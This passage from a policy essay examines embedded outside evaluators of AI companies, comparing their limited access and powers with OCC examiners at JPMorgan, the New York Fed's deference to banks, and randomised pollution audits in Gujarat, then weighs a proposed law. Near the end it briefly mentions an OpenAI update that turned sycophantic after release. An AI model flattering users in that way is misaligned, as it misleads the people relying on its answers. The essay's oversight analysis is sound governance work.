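OpenAI's assessors would probably miss a message like that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack. Apollo may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to more people and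 that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks in October. Apollo can check this if it has the system's records. If those records are outside its scope, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo may say only that it asked for confirmation and didn't get it. The rule protects OpenAI from published gossip, but OpenAI also learns from these requests what its staff have been talking about, and an engineer who knows this may keep quiet.

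Transluce has a better way to escalate disputes. It can take a disagreement about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. Transluce can't stop a release itself, but it can give evidence to people who can delay one. A bank's internal auditors have a similar relationship with its board.

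### What resident examiners did at JPMorgan

Anthropic likened METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison is only partly reassuring. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan during the London Whale trades, and the Senate subcommittee that investigated the losses criticised the OCC as well as the bank.

The examiners had come close to finding the problem in 2010, when they reviewed the Chief Investment Office and told it to document its investment decisions better. Ina Drew, who ran the unit, objected that senior executives, including Jamie Dimon, already understood those decisions and that there was little need for more limits, controls or reports. The OCC did not check whether the unit had complied.

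Early in 2012, the bank's own reports showed the OCC that the unit was breaching its limits, but the examiners did not investigate. They did not notice when some of the unit's monthly reports then stopped arriving, or question the new risk model that halved the unit's value at risk. When newspapers wrote about the trades in April, the OCC at first accepted the bank's assurance that they were hedges.

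JPMorgan made the examiners' job harder. It left figures for the credit derivatives out of its standard reports, and in January it told the OCC that it planned to shrink the portfolio, which then grew enormously. The OCC's chief examiner at the bank also recalled that executives once yelled at examiners and called them "stupid".

Still, several of the warnings were already in the OCC's possession, so better access would not have been enough. Somebody had to read the reports with a particular question in mind. METR's project at Anthropic has an advantage here, because its staff spent 11 weeks on one question instead of receiving routine reports about everything. The disadvantage is their number. Two and a half people working for 11 weeks do about as much work as 65 examiners do in two days. (JPMorgan is a far bigger organisation than Anthropic, so this exaggerates the difference in coverage.)

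The larger difference is legal authority. Federal law lets national bank examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The OCC can order a bank to end an unsafe practice, fine it, or ban its executives from the industry. In January 2013 it ordered JPMorgan to repair its controls, and that September it fined the bank $300 million. METR and Transluce have no such powers. If OpenAI refuses Transluce's request for more data, Transluce can report the refusal and explain how it affected the conclusions.

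The evaluators have more freedom than bank examiners only in publishing their findings. Bank examiners' findings are generally confidential, and the public learned what the OCC had missed because the Senate investigated. METR could tell everyone within days of finishing that Anthropic had redacted most of its best evidence.

### Deference at the New York Fed

Legal powers achieve little when examiners are reluctant to use them. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many of the largest American banking groups, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why it had missed the risks that led to the financial crisis. Beim's confidential *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) drew on interviews with the people who did the supervising.

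Beim found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks and to their own superiors. Staff were afraid to speak up, and the search for consensus tended to weaken their concerns. One employee said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim recommended a culture in which supervisors question what banks tell them and disagree with each other more openly.

The interviews can't show how much damage the deference did, and people looking back on a crisis may blame the culture for risks that nobody had understood. But the finding is striking because the New York Fed itself had commissioned the report, and because its examiners did not need the banks' permission to be there.

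METR needs permission to do its work, and an evaluator that embarrasses Anthropic too badly could find it harder to get access next year. METR also faces social pressure. Gyges quotes its disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre which also hosts some of those employees. Individual Transluce staff members need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but a company could also use them to turn away somebody difficult.

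METR's reputation also gives it a reason to disagree with its hosts, since an evaluator that always agreed with them would soon be useless to them. Its disagreement with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold is some evidence that this incentive works, but it doesn't show how many other disagreements were softened in conversation first.

### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence about how to keep outside evaluators honest comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose clients.

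Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system, while the other 240 continued to hire auditors as before.

In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

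Under the old system, auditors hid most violations. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. They often recorded readings just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied.

The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group. The reductions were concentrated among the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of punishment by the regulator. This matters more than the improvement in reporting because it shows that honest audits can change what a company does when they are read by someone who can punish it.

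Duflo and colleagues introduced these features together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The AI arrangements include only some of them.

| Feature | In Gujarat | At Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | Random | Each company chose the organisations it would admit |
| Payment | A fixed fee from a central pool | METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies. METR lives mainly on donations. |
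| Rechecking | Independent staff repeated some measurements | No comparable programme announced |
| Pay for accuracy | Yes, in the second year | No comparable scheme announced |
| Who received the results | A regulator that could punish the plant | The public, with some evidence missing, and for Transluce's work a board committee too |

Independent payment removes the most obvious conflict, but the Gujarat system also relied on random assignment and rechecking. Random assignment may be impractical when so few organisations can do the work, although Apollo and METR could perhaps swap companies every year. Rechecking looks more feasible, because a second evaluator could sign the same confidentiality agreement and repeat a random tenth of the first one's analyses inside the company's offices. Nobody would need to publish a trade secret, and redactions would matter less because another independent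 team would have seen the evidence.

The harder problem is deciding what a correct answer is. Two competent technicians with the same instrument should get similar readings from a chimney, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, adds that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for anyone to verify. If two evaluators disagree about a model, one may be too lenient, or they may have made different reasonable assumptions. Rechecking would work better at first on narrow factual matters, such as whether a monitoring system covered all the models it was supposed to cover.

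### From invitation to law

*The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015), a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, proposes adding external auditors and supervisors to the lines-of-defence model as a fourth line. Both already existed, so the main change would be closer cooperation with the bank's internal auditors, including regular exchanges of information. Internal auditors know the organisation better than outsiders do but may hesitate to contradict its managers.

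As with the first three lines, each group may leave the work to the others. JPMorgan had risk staff, internal auditors and resident examiners, and none of them stopped the portfolio from growing. AI companies also have the opposite problem from the one Arndorfer and Minto were trying to solve. In mid-2025 hardly any showed signs of an internal audit function, so METR may find nobody in the third line to exchange information with. METR might then become a substitute for internal audit, but without a permanent role or a board that has to listen to it.

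Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) accepts that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions. A law could give them more weight, and Amodei proposed one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. It would require risk assessments, testing by outsiders and evaluators inside the leading laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

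This would answer one of Gyges's objections, because a company could no longer remove the evaluators at will. It would not by itself make them independent or numerous enough. That would depend on who chose and paid them, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that the government should choose them and collect the money for their pay from the companies.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase usually means that an industry has bent its regulator to its own interests. Anthropic could afford embedded evaluators more easily than a small rival could, and it might help write the standards those evaluators apply. Limiting the law to the few companies that train the most powerful models would reduce the burden on small rivals. The companies it covered could still influence the standards just as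 much, since they have most of the expertise that a regulator would need to draw on.

The power to block training would also come too early to help with many of the failures described here. OpenAI's sycophantic update went wrong after its release, and Meta's scam advertisements had been running for years. A regulator would need the power to restrict or withdraw a system already in use, which the European Union has given itself for general-purpose models. It would also need somebody inside the company who was free to tell it when to use that power.
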